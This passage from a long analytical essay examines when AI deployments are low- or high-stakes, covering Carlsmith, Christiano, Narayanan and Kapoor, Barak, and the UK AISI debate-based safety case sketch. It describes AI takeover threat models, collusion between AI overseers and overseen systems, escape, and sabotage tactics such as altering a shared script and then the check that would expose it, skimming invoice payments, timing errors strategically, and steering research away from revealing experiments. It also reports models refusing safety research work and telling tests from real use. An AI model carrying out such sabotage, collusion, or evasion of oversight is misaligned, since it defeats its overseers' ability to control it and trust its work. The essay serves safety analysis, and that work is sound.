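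These designs are well suited to catching an agent that misbehaves readily. Taking a minor forbidden option shows that an agent can't be trusted with a major one. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the agent might be honest or might be waiting for an option worth taking. Yudkowsky's point 14 is about the agent that waits, and making the office workflow more realistic doesn't remove that problem unless the agent also believes it could win.

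### Four years of gradual progress

The 2026 reviewer of *AGI Ruin*, who is not an alignment researcher, agreed with most of its points but came away with a lower opinion of the argument. He thought it relied too heavily on undefined phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "dangerous level of intelligence". An AI that behaves well can always count as not yet powerful enough, so the essay gives little indication of when its warnings should start to come true. Christiano had replied to the essay a week after it appeared, agreeing with about half of it, and the reviewer judged that his predictions had proved more accurate. For example, developers did train AI systems on many short tasks, and scientists did work closely with them long before the systems could run large projects alone.

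The reviewer mainly objected to the assumed leap from safe training to lethal use. The reviewer argued that methods that worked on a harmless system only have to work on the next, slightly more capable version, not immediately on a superintelligence. Developers can then use that version to help improve the methods. Yudkowsky had predicted that fast gains in capability would break many safeguards at roughly the same time. According to the reviewer, no such jump in capability had come by 2026, even though AI was already doing much of the work in AI research.

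Commenters disagreed about how reassuring this was. One suggested that the danger might stay at zero until capability crossed a threshold and then rise. If AI starts 50 units below the threshold and gains one unit a month, people will see four years of steady, harmless progress, and then the danger will begin after a monthly gain no larger than any other. Another doubted that developers would always have time to update their defences before a more intelligent system made a drastic decision.

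They also argued about whether developers can choose which abilities to improve. Yudkowsky had written that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The reviewer thought this had proved wrong in the way that mattered, because companies were spending billions of dollars to train particular skills, and those skills improved much faster than the rest. Habryka replied that specialised training helps only a little beyond the general frontier, and that new generations of models tend to be better at almost everything. Another commenter leaned towards the reviewer's view because this kind of training had seemed to generalise little in earlier models. Nobody in the discussion had the companies' own measurements.

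The reviewer may be right, but software engineering is among the skills that companies have trained hardest, and the AI in Shlegeris's datacentre would need it. Selective training makes an agent safer only if it leaves out the abilities that are dangerous where the agent works.

Gradual progress can change the stakes suddenly when a plan has many steps. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the plan about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it will complete the plan 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Developers who looked only at completed plans would see almost no successes until the agent was already dangerous. Measuring its error rate on single steps would give them much more warning, unless the agent was making some of the errors on purpose.

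## Replies that stakes depend on access and defences, 2024 to 2026

Whether an AI could take over the world depends on the world as well as on the AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith based a reply on this point in 2024, when he examined the common claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" because they can't learn from failure.

Carlsmith thinks the phrase implies less than it seems to. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they assume it contains no deadly poison and won't get to learn from the mistake if they are wrong. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely, so having only one chance is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. People also get some very difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, usually by practising in safer conditions that resemble the real ones. Carlsmith thinks a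 core part of the worry is that this kind of practice won't work for AI, perhaps because the AI will be working against it.

He then asks whether there has to be a critical try. He places it at the moment when AI first gets a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, people are safe because AI can't take over. Once it can, their safety depends on it not choosing to, and they may not know that they have reached that point.

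### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds, which differ in how many AI agents have to act and how closely together:

- *Unilateral*: one AI agent could take over without help from any other. He thinks people may be able to prevent this permanently and should try to.
- *Coordination*: a set of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to work together. This is harder to prevent, and he thinks it will probably happen eventually if AI development continues unabated.
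- *Short-term correlation*: humans would lose control if a set of agents all sought power within a fairly short period, even without coordinating. This is harder still to prevent, because cutting the agents off from one another isn't enough.
- *Long-term correlation*: humans would lose control if the agents did the same over a fairly long period. This is easier to prevent than the short-term kind, because people have more time to notice each attempt and correct it.

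A unilateral advantage depends on how strong everyone else is. Suppose an AI can find software flaws as well as the best team of human hackers. If nobody else has anything like it, it might be able to break into most banks and power stations. But if the owners of those systems have spent a year using the same AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, there will be much less left to exploit, even though the AI's ability hasn't changed. Carlsmith proposes keeping "the world" powerful enough, relative to each agent, that none could ever win alone. He admits this will be difficult if an agent can gain power very quickly by copying or improving itself, or if one agent starts far ahead of the rest.

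It may take another superintelligent AI to stop a superintelligent hacker, or to supervise an AI whose behaviour people can't follow. But relying on AIs to keep one another from gaining a unilateral advantage may create a coordination advantage, since they could take over if they joined forces.

Carlsmith points out that highly capable agents don't automatically make nearly every setting high-stakes. The agents might need private channels to plan together, and people might be able to deny them such channels. People could also rely less on AI agents, for instance by using AI systems that aren't agents, or tools whose properties humans can verify. But he finds the dependence on agents "worryingly hard to avoid".

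Correlation between failures matters because people can recover more easily from one failure than from several at once. Suppose two AI systems escape from their developers at random times in the same year, and people can cope with one escaped system but not two at once. If containing each system takes a week, there is about a 4% chance that the escapes overlap. If it takes six months, the chance is 75%. A fast response therefore helps a lot, but only while the escapes are independent. A war might give both systems a better chance of success in the same week. One visible escape might also prompt others, because it weakens human control or because other systems want a share of what the first one gains.

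Preventing decisive advantages is a weaker aim than keeping stakes low. An AI that could never disempower humanity might still be able to kill a million people or ruin the company that uses it. Christiano's 2021 condition for low stakes is stricter and covers all AI systems together, so a set of agents with a coordination advantage would violate it even if none of them could do much harm alone.

### Options as capability plus environment

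Carlsmith developed the idea in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, published in September 2025. He treats an AI's options as depending on both its capabilities and its environment, which he divides into two parts. The local environment is where developers mean the AI to run, and they might improve it by tightening security at their own laboratory. The broader environment is the rest of the world, which governments might improve by agreeing on how to respond if an AI escapes.

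Either part can include both oversight, which detects bad behaviour and responds to it, and static barriers. In a prison, the guards provide oversight and the bars are a static barrier.

This fits the practical reading of ρ, which counts only the harmful outputs an agent could find if it tried. Developers can lower that ρ by limiting what the agent can find or by changing the environment so that what it finds is less useful. The first method is mostly unavailable for a true superintelligence, which by definition far exceeds humans at every cognitive task, so developers would have to rely mainly on the second.

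The main obstacle, in Carlsmith's view, is superhuman strategies. Some are plans that people couldn't have thought of, and some are plans they can't recognise as dangerous even while watching them. An auditor may stop a fraud she had never imagined when she sees money going to an unknown account. But she might approve every step of a fraud made up of a thousand ordinary-looking price changes that together enrich an accomplice. People who design barriers have to anticipate a plan, while overseers only have to recognise the danger when they see it. Oversight can therefore work against the first kind of plan but not the second.

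Even overseers who can recognise every bad action may be too few or too slow. If a company checks a random 10% of an agent's actions, a plan that needs only three actions goes entirely unchecked 73% of the time. Checking everything doesn't help if the agent can take all its bad actions within a minute and the overseers need an hour to respond.

Carlsmith concedes that blocking a superintelligence's options would probably take superhuman help. Ideally that help would come from sources people can trust not to scheme against them, such as a group of humans and weak AI systems organized to perform better together than any of them could alone. Otherwise people would have to use AI that might collude with the system it is guarding, such as another copy of the same model.

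Developers can make collusion harder by inserting known bad outputs to check that the overseer flags them, rewording messages to destroy hidden signals, and limiting the channels between the two systems. But a superintelligence might also collude in superhuman ways, so the original problem would recur with the overseer. Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted AI in this way "extremely dicey".

He is much more hopeful about AI systems that can improve the world's defences but can't defeat them. People could more easily foresee and detect their plans, though he warns that an AI that is roughly human-level overall may be superhuman at some things. People could use such systems to strengthen their defences and to learn how to give later systems safe motivations.

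Even partly successful defences can also matter. An agent that wants power should try to take it only if it expects to do better that way than by cooperating, and better defences lower its chance of success. Carlsmith also suggests making cooperation more attractive, for example by giving an AI limited control of a safe computing cluster. The setting would still be high-stakes, but a catastrophe would be less likely.

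Developers can test their defences by asking a skilled team to defeat them. If an escape would take five steps, the team can attempt each step separately while the developers make sure that no success leads to an actual escape. This is one of the few practical ways to estimate how much harm an agent could do without letting it do any. But the team must be roughly as capable as the AI it stands in for, and may still miss a route that the AI would find.

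Carlsmith thinks people should be very sceptical of any plan that depends on confining a full superintelligence without trusted, better-than-human help, but he doesn't think this rules out controlling the weaker systems that come first.

### A race between an agent and its defenders

How long the defences hold depends on how fast each side improves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one number can measure strength. The defenders start 8 times stronger than the agent and double in strength every 6 months, while the agent doubles every 4. After t months their strengths are

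defenders = 8 × 2^(t/6), agent = 2^(t/4).

Since 8 is 2³, the agent and the defenders are equally strong when 3 + t/6 = t/4, which gives t = 36 months. The defenders are still twice as strong as the agent after two years, but only half as strong after four.

If defenders start 8 times ahead and both sides double at the same rate, the defenders stay 8 times ahead. If attackers double faster, a bigger head start only delays parity. For example, when attackers double every 4 months and defenders every 6, starting 16 times ahead instead of 8 delays parity by one year. Keeping the 8-fold head start but having defenders double every 5 months delays it by two years.

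Parity may be the wrong threshold, though, because an attacker needs to find only one hole that the defenders have left open. If a quarter of the defenders' strength is enough, the agent can win after only 12 months. Where defence is easier than attack, the agent would need more than parity and the defences would last longer.

The obvious way for defenders to match the agent's rate of improvement is to use the same AI, but they have to adopt it promptly. If they have 8 times the agent's resources but always run a model that is 12 months old, they are three doublings behind, which cancels their advantage. With a delay of 6 months, they would stay almost three times ahead.

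This strategy also means that much of the defenders' strength comes from AI agents. The defenders can rely on that strength only if the agents stay on their side, which is why Carlsmith worries about coordination even where no single agent could win.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more optimistic. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that discussions of superintelligence confuse capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but tools and knowledge have given them the power to change the planet's climate.

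Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They divide the feared loss of control into two steps. Greater capability first gives AI systems more power, and the powerful systems then act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step is unstoppable, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent greater capability from giving AI systems more power.

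Many of the methods they suggest come from ordinary computer security and engineering. *Least privilege* means giving a system only the access its task needs. A refund agent, for example, might be able to return money only to the card that paid for an order, and never more than the price. Companies can also make actions reversible, for instance by holding each transfer for a day, and install circuit breakers that stop everything when a limit is reached. If a breaker halts all refunds once they total $20,000 in an hour, the company can lose no more than that before somebody looks. The limit holds however intelligent the agent is and however many copies are running, as long as it can't alter the breaker or find another way to pay.

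Narayanan and Kapoor also want defences "downstream" of the AI, where its actions would do harm. A model that writes a persuasive email may have no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Training it to refuse would either block honest uses or fail to stop determined criminals. Email filters, browser protections and secure operating systems protect against fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against a misaligned AI, including one that escapes and copies itself.

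Their case depends partly on the expectation that a company will give an AI consequential decisions only after it has done well in less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes its instructions too literally, but a much weaker one to Bostrom's treacherous turn, since an AI that was waiting for more power would behave well on small tasks like this one.

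Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception and rely on downstream defences if detection fails. These are real advantages, but they don't show that detection will improve as fast as deception does.

They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If so, the human reader is a much less dangerous output channel than Chalmers feared. They note that some AI persuasion experiments asked people to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that would go to charity. This is a fair criticism of the evidence for superhuman persuasion, but it isn't evidence that such persuasion is impossible. An agent also doesn't always need superhuman persuasion, because human fraudsters already persuade clerks to make ruinous payments,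 and an agent that matched them could try it on thousands of clerks at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite their earlier survey as evidence that organisations are cautious. It covered about 50 uses of statistics to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most relied on simple methods that were decades old. The two also observe that self-driving companies with poor safety records tended to fail, but concede that social media was different because it is hard to prove which product caused which harm. People are less cautious with coding agents, and experienced users of Claude Code often let it act without approving each step.

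The essay leaves out military AI. It also accepts that one agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data, and treats this mainly as a problem of concentrated power. Both cases fit its theory because they involve exceptional access, but they also show that the theory is reassuring only where people limit access.

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more emphasis on preparing for rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced in their first tests. They still think human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They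 want several defences, including alignment, and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A company can limit its own agent's access but cannot control what a stranger does with a similar one, so protection has to depend more on defences in the broader environment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up to the 2025 essay, warns that governments that do not invest heavily in resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective measures, such as restricting who may have powerful AI. The reassurance therefore depends on that investment, which makes it much more conditional than the phrase "normal technology" might suggest.

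The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect can also weaken their argument. It delays putting AI in charge of the power grid, but it may also delay using AI to defend the grid. In the race above, a year's delay erased an eightfold advantage.

### Access that nobody granted

Critics respond that a capable agent can acquire access that nobody gave it. Finding ways to gain access is one of the things a capable agent is good at, so its power can't be set separately from its capability. Least privilege controls the permissions an agent officially has, but software often allows more than its owners intended. An agent that may only label messages might discover that a flaw in the ticketing program exposes a password for the company's bank account.

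The stakes depend on everything the agent can find a way to do, not only on the tools its developers gave it. Each gain in access can also make the next one easier, as when a stolen password opens a system that stores ten more.

The best response to this objection is that agents must act to gain access, and people can defend against those actions too. An escaped AI needs computers to run on and probably money to pay for them. The companies that provide computing and financial services already have to deal with human thieves. If an agent has to pass three independent barriers and each stops 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand gets through.

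That figure depends heavily on the barriers being independent. If the same AI model guards all three, a trick that gets past it once will probably work again, and close to one in ten attempts could succeed. A more capable agent may also be better at getting past every barrier. If each stopped only 40% of attempts, about 22% would get through all three.

The critics are right that an agent's official permissions don't limit what it can do, but it doesn't follow that a capable agent can obtain whatever access it wants. Neither side can settle the question in general, because the answer depends on which flaws exist in a particular agent's surroundings and whether the agent can find them before the defenders do.

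### Access that people choose to give

An agent may not have to steal anything if people give it control. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Christiano argues that AI systems will eventually be in a position to disempower humanity unless people deliberately change how they deploy them. He imagines a world where nothing bad has happened yet and people have given AI systems the jobs of designing and running factories and data centres, writing most of the code, making most trades and fighting any war that breaks out.

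As in the gradual decline he described to Filan, people understand less and less of what is going on. It then becomes tempting to train AI systems by letting them act and rewarding whatever turns out well. Events also move too fast for people to supervise, so other AI systems do most of the monitoring, and even law enforcement.

Christiano doesn't think it's necessarily bad for AI systems to be able to take over by acting together. They could also do so in his optimistic futures, but people there don't put them in that position until there is good reason to believe the systems won't take over. When he gave the talk, he thought people would probably be fine if every system trained with deep learning suddenly turned against them. The danger he describes comes both from greater capability and from how much of the world people hand over to AI systems.

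In that world, one misbehaving system isn't usually a serious problem, because others would oppose it or alert a human. Christiano worries about many systems failing together. He compares this to a coup, in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others will do. Suppose 100 AI systems run a country's infrastructure and any 40 of them could seize control together. A system that wants power but expects the other 99 to behave does best by behaving too. If the same system, with the same abilities and access, expects 50 others to revolt, it does best by joining them.

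A war or a few strange failures could therefore tip the whole group from obedience to revolt. The fewer systems a takeover needs, the less stable the situation. If five systems were enough instead of 40, a small group could make the outcome obvious to everyone else.

A developer who measured the stakes one agent at a time would miss this, because each of the 100 systems might have little leverage until others revolted.

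Christiano presents these outcomes as plausible, with probabilities in the tens of percent, and expects clear experimental evidence beforehand if the problem is real. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks that deployment has a large effect on the stakes. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep control because losing it would be bad for business, whereas Christiano describes a series of individually sensible decisions that give it away.

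### Is there a sharp before and after?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that, if AI gains power gradually, people could learn from small disasters in time to prevent a large one. They divide the future into Before and After. Before, AI isn't powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. People can test AI safely only Before, but the results have to hold After.

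Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army.

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) argued that the story about Bob left out everything between the town and the dictatorship. He expected many generations of Bobs, who would first do an intern's work, then a manager's, and might go on to govern a town and then a province. The book's scenario requires all of them to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak found very unlikely. He expected failures to get larger along the way, so that if people did fail, they would have "had many shots and missed them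 all".

Yudkowsky replied that moving gradually between the two periods doesn't remove the need to generalise from one to the other, because at some point a failure kills the people who would have learned from it. This also answers a reviewer who thought the book's scenario required a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems, since gradual change can still lead to such a failure.

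Another commenter agreed that the two periods differ but argued that the difference has to matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A third replied that this difference obviously does, because an AI that can confidently take over has a reason to betray people that a weaker AI mostly lacks. That seems right for an AI that wants power, but the new opportunity may change little for one that doesn't.

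Barak did not deny that After might come. When pressed, he agreed that if AI systems were deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure and all suddenly turned malicious, they could cause almost any amount of damage, possibly including human extinction. But he disagreed about what people could learn before then. A commenter suggested that he was using solutions to problems A, B and C to predict success on a different problem, D. Barak instead saw a long series of similar problems, with people using what they learned from the first n to handle the next.

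The size of the steps depends on the speed of progress. Barak cited measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He took this length to be quadrupling every year, which would leave useful gaps between, say, an AI that matches one expert hacker and an AI that matches a national agency. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months at the rate Barak assumed but only 12 at the newer one, which leaves people less time to learn from each intermediate step.

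Whether the failures will be visible depends on the AI systems' goals. Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of success if it tried to take over today, while its successors will have a 95% chance. If it expects them to replace it and have different goals, it gains nothing by waiting, so it might try now, which would give people a warning. If it expects them to share its goals, it does better by waiting. Barak doubted that a model would both care only about taking over and identify with later models strongly enough to wait for them.

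One commenter described how things could go badly if Barak was wrong. In this scenario, AI systems with shared goals learn to hide them reliably at a capability level of 60, and takeover becomes possible at 100. Researchers can then catch and study only systems below 60, which may differ from the rest because they are bad at hiding their goals. Just below 60, a safety method that seems to remove scheming might only have made the AI better at concealing it. Barak accepted that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but still thought current models could provide useful insights.

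Seeing failures doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix their cause. A commenter described a cycle in which a company notices a problem, applies a patch that makes it rarer, then builds a more capable model in which what remains of the problem is harder to detect. Another objected that current methods make AI failures less frequent but don't limit how bad they can be. Barak agreed that existing methods won't be enough and said he didn't expect people to succeed by default.

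Both sides mostly attributed the crossing from Before to After to AI becoming more capable. Carlsmith's and Christiano's arguments imply that it can also happen without any new training. A model may be unable to take over while it advises power grid engineers, but able to once it runs every grid in the country. People could reverse the crossing by improving defences before the model acted. Developers who repeat their safety tests only when they train a new model would miss both changes.

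## A 2025 attempt to show that one setting is low-stakes

Whether access and defences can keep stakes low depends on the setting. In May 2025, Buhl and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, worked through one setting in detail. They imagined an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research, and asked how the company could argue that the agent won't sabotage this research, for example by producing false results, even though it is able to.

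Their answer is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It divides one broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. It also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the argument if true. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries followed.

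Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but follow too little of the practice behind it. Safety cases for AI tend to justify a finished system at release. In aviation, engineers build the argument while they design the aircraft and keep revising it until the aircraft is retired. Continued revision matters for judging stakes because a setting may stop being low-stakes if the agent improves.

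Buhl and colleagues call their version a sketch, since much of the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet, and they say it isn't a strong argument with current techniques. It has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play a debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Because training continues while the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher level, ε.
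4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Debate training is meant to help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a model that imitates a human judge settles the small points on which they ultimately disagree. Training rewards the systems accordingly, in the hope that honesty becomes the best strategy for both. One obstacle is that a dishonest debater may give an argument with a flaw that neither side can find in a practical amount of time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which appeared a month after the sketch, proposes mitigating this by having one debater divide the problem into smaller claims and the other estimate how likely each is to be true. Two other obstacles remain. The systems might avoid trying strategies that they don't want training to reinforce, and human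 judges might be wrong in systematic ways. If debate overcame these obstacles, it would limit how often the agent errs, but the company would still need the fourth claim to show that the remaining errors are tolerable.

### An oracle and an offline datacentre

The company runs two copies of the system. One is an oracle that discusses research ideas with the developers and can't run code. The company logs and monitors these conversations, partly to detect attempts at manipulation.

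The other copy is an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers occasionally send it a question, such as how a program that lets an AI operate a computer should store information for later use. The agent can then use the datacentre however it likes for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and do work that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

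The developers use debates to evaluate every action the agent takes, and they retrain the agent every k steps. They check the finished paper more strictly. A version of the model trained to assess papers debates it n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 50% chance of passing each debate, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten. But a paper that exploited a blind spot in the judge might be as likely to pass all ten debates as to pass one.

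Buhl and colleagues give several reasons to think this setting is low-stakes. The oracle can affect the world only by persuading people, and the agent can affect it only through what leaves the datacentre. The resets limit how many actions the agent can coordinate. Retraining removes the kinds of misbehaviour that debates catch. The company also doesn't ask questions that call for value judgements, on which human judges are more likely to be biased.

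They also assume that the system isn't *extremely* superhuman. This assumption is about the agent, so they are using the practical reading of ρ, which counts only the harmful outputs an agent could find. On the literal reading, a channel that can carry a whole research paper would almost certainly be high-stakes.

### Counting bad actions

BoMAI was designed to have no reason to influence the outside world. Buhl and colleagues instead assume the worst about their agent's intentions and ask how much harm it could do with the errors that remain after training. Because they can't predict where the debates will fail or what the resulting errors will do, they treat every error as if a supremely competent adversary had chosen it to cause as much harm as possible.

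They consider three kinds of harm: false research, malicious code that leaves the datacentre along with the results, and the agent's escape. They work through only the first. The oracle would need a separate argument about persuasion, blackmail and bad advice, and the company would also have to show that the two copies can't secretly cooperate.

Let Z be the fewest bad actions the agent would need to sabotage the research. The fourth claim holds if the agent is sufficiently unlikely to take Z bad actions in a single run. The sketch doesn't give a value for Z, so experts would have to estimate it by working out how the sabotage could succeed.

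As an illustration, take a run of 1,000 actions with an error rate of ε = 0.001, so that the agent makes one error per run on average. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly j errors is

C(1000, j) × 0.001^j × 0.999^(1000−j),

where C(1000, j) is the number of ways to choose which j actions are the bad ones. Adding up the probabilities for Z errors or more gives the following:

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance of at least that many in one run |
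|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 1 | 63% |

If sabotage takes five bad actions, the company might accept a 0.4% risk in a single run for an important result. It should be more reluctant to accept that risk routinely, because over 200 runs there is a 52% chance that at least one run contains five bad actions.

If the agent became a better programmer, it could fake the results of five experiments with two bad actions instead of five. It would alter a script that all five experiments share, then alter the test that would have revealed the change. Z would fall from 5 to 2, and the risk per run would rise from 0.4% to 26%, even though the agent's access and error rate had not changed. This is what the critics mean when they say that capability by itself can make a setting high-stakes.

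The developers would have to reduce the error rate about elevenfold to get the risk back to 0.4%. If a later agent needed only one bad action, they would have to reduce the original rate about 275-fold, to fewer than four errors per million actions. That would be close to the worst-case requirement they were supposed to avoid by working in a low-stakes setting.

The company can also change the environment. Suppose Z is 2 and the company replaces one run of 1,000 actions with ten runs of 100, resetting the datacentre after each. The chance of two errors in the same run falls from 26% to 4.5%. The company could also have a separate system repeat the key experiments, so that the agent would have to corrupt more things to succeed. Both sides of the wider dispute are therefore right about Z, since a more capable agent can lower it and better defences can raise it.

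These numbers mean little until the company decides what counts as one action, which Buhl and colleagues list as an open question. Sabotage may well take several actions if each is a single command, but one bad action could contain the entire plan if an action is a whole experiment.

### Errors that training doesn't remove

The calculation with Z treats outcomes as either acceptable or unacceptable. For losses that come in all sizes, Buhl and colleagues suggest extending Christiano's regret bound to

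O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term is Christiano's original bound, which assumes a perfect training objective. The second covers the errors that remain even when debate training has gone as well as it can. Out of T decisions, up to ε′T are wrong, and each can add up to ρ to the total loss. This term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per decision no longer shrinks towards zero as the AI makes more decisions, but levels off at about ρε′.

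In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions worth 100 units each, with ρ = 10 and k = 100, the first term was 100,000. If ε′ is 0.001, the second term is only 100, and it wouldn't overtake the first until the AI had made ten billion decisions.

But if ρ is so large that one error can lose 100,000 units, the second term alone equals the total value of all the decisions, so the bound guarantees nothing even in the very long run. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each error can cancel the gains from a thousand good decisions.

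### When errors come together

The table assumes that errors occur independently. But an agent that misreads the format of a dataset may repeat the mistake in every analysis that uses it. If errors always came in groups of five, and the average rate stayed at 0.001, the chance of at least five in a run would be 18% instead of 0.4%. Most runs would contain no errors, so the agent might even seem more reliable.

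A hostile agent could do much better than this. UK AISI observes in its alignment research agenda, published in the same month as the sketch, that standard learning theory treats failures as random, whereas in the worst case an AI chooses them strategically. Over 100 runs of 1,000 actions, an error rate of 0.001 allows 100 errors. If they fall at random, the expected number of runs with five or more is about 0.4. An agent that chose when to err could sabotage 20 runs with five errors each, without exceeding the permitted average.

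Buhl and colleagues recognise this danger. The main failure they consider is an agent that misbehaves specifically where the debates can't catch it, so that its few errors add up to a plan. But an average error rate is a poor defence against such an agent. Treating each error as maximally harmful but its timing as random combines a very pessimistic assumption with a very optimistic one. The company would need a limit on the number of bad actions in *every* run, and debate training doesn't obviously provide one.

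The third and fourth claims also depend on each other. Retraining is supposed to keep the error rate low, but this works only if the company can survive the errors that come before each correction. Suppose an unfamiliar kind of question raises the error rate to 10%, and the agent takes 100 actions before the developers correct it. The chance of at least five errors in that time is 98%. The argument therefore requires Z to be large compared with the number of errors in a bad period, not just in an average run.

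### Four ways the fourth claim could fail

One possible defeater that Buhl and colleagues list for the fourth claim is that the agent may become more capable while it is in use. Their scheme relies on continued training to keep the agent honest, but that training may also teach the agent more effective ways to do harm, and so lower Z. An estimate of Z made before release would then be out of date, which supports Feakins and colleagues' view that a safety case needs revising throughout a system's life.

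The agent could also commit subtle sabotage over a long period by making statements that are misleading but not false. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025), a co-author of the sketch, gives the example of an AI whose answers are all reasonable but systematically steer its users away from one line of research. Suppose the agent chooses each time from ten equally good experiments, one of which would reveal something it wants to hide. It can always pick one of the other nine. None of these choices is an error, so they don't count towards ε, and the problem would go undetected whatever the value of Z.

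Pfau and his colleagues hope to prevent this by making an AI choose more or less randomly among equally good answers. An honest agent that chose at random would have only about a 0.5% chance of avoiding the revealing experiment 50 times in a row. Pfau says the most direct way to train for this randomness is impractical when the answers are text or code, because there are so many possible answers. The team was looking for a weaker condition under which the choices would still pass a limited set of tests for randomness.

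The argument also fails if one run can build on another. At an average of one error per run, five runs together have a 56% chance of containing at least five errors, so if the agent can combine its work across runs, the resets achieve very little. The agent might do this by interfering with the reset. Buhl and colleagues also mention that runs might coordinate without exchanging messages, because they use the same underlying model. The agent in each run could work out what it would do in the others and act accordingly, as two friends who get separated in a shop might both go to the entrance. More ordinarily, if developers attach the agent's paper from last week to this week's question, whatever the agent put in that paper reaches the next run.

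Finally, people may not follow the procedure. A company in a hurry could skip a reset or use a paper that failed one of its debates. The agent might also tamper with its own retraining. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular outside checks to confirm that the company is acting as described in the safety case.

### A similar agent that others call high-stakes

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, classify a similar setting as high-stakes. Their hypothetical agent also works inside an AI company, where it prepares datasets for training specialised models, such as one that turns a partner company's invoices into spreadsheets. It can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. It runs code in an isolated environment, but it can also read the company's code and use its internal messaging system.

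Balesni and colleagues give two reasons for the label: the agent can directly influence future AI systems, and it acts alone for long stretches. In their example attack, the agent replaces a small percentage of the payment addresses in the invoice data with the address of a digital wallet it controls. The partner's new model then learns to send some of the money there. They imagine a test in which the agent succeeds about half the time when told to attempt this. A few lines in the script that builds the dataset might be enough, so Z could easily be 1.

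The agent in the UK sketch is considerably more capable, since its tasks would take a person 5 to 15 days, but Buhl and colleagues can call its setting low-stakes because they give it much less access. It has no messaging system, and its work leaves the datacentre only as a paper that has to pass repeated checks. The comparison gives some support to the view that access matters at least as much as ability.

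But both of Balesni and colleagues' reasons also apply to the UK agent. It works alone for 12 hours at a time, and its research is meant to improve AI systems. The main difference is that a person reads its paper before anyone acts on it, whereas the other agent's dataset goes more or less straight into a new model. The protection this gives depends on whether the reader can spot a flaw that the debates missed, and a capable agent would take her into account when writing the paper.

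AISI's own researchers have since called a similar job high-stakes, because misbehaviour in it could undermine safety-critical work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI lab. They studied coding assistants, not an agent confined to an offline datacentre, so their label doesn't contradict the 2025 sketch. But it suggests that AI research isn't a low-stakes job in itself, and that the low-stakes claim depends on the precautions around it.

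Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by the four models they tested, though two of them often refused to help with safety research. Those two could also distinguish the sabotage tests from real use when asked, so their good behaviour is only modest evidence of what they would do outside a test. The results also don't show how many bad actions a saboteur would need.

### What the company does with the paper

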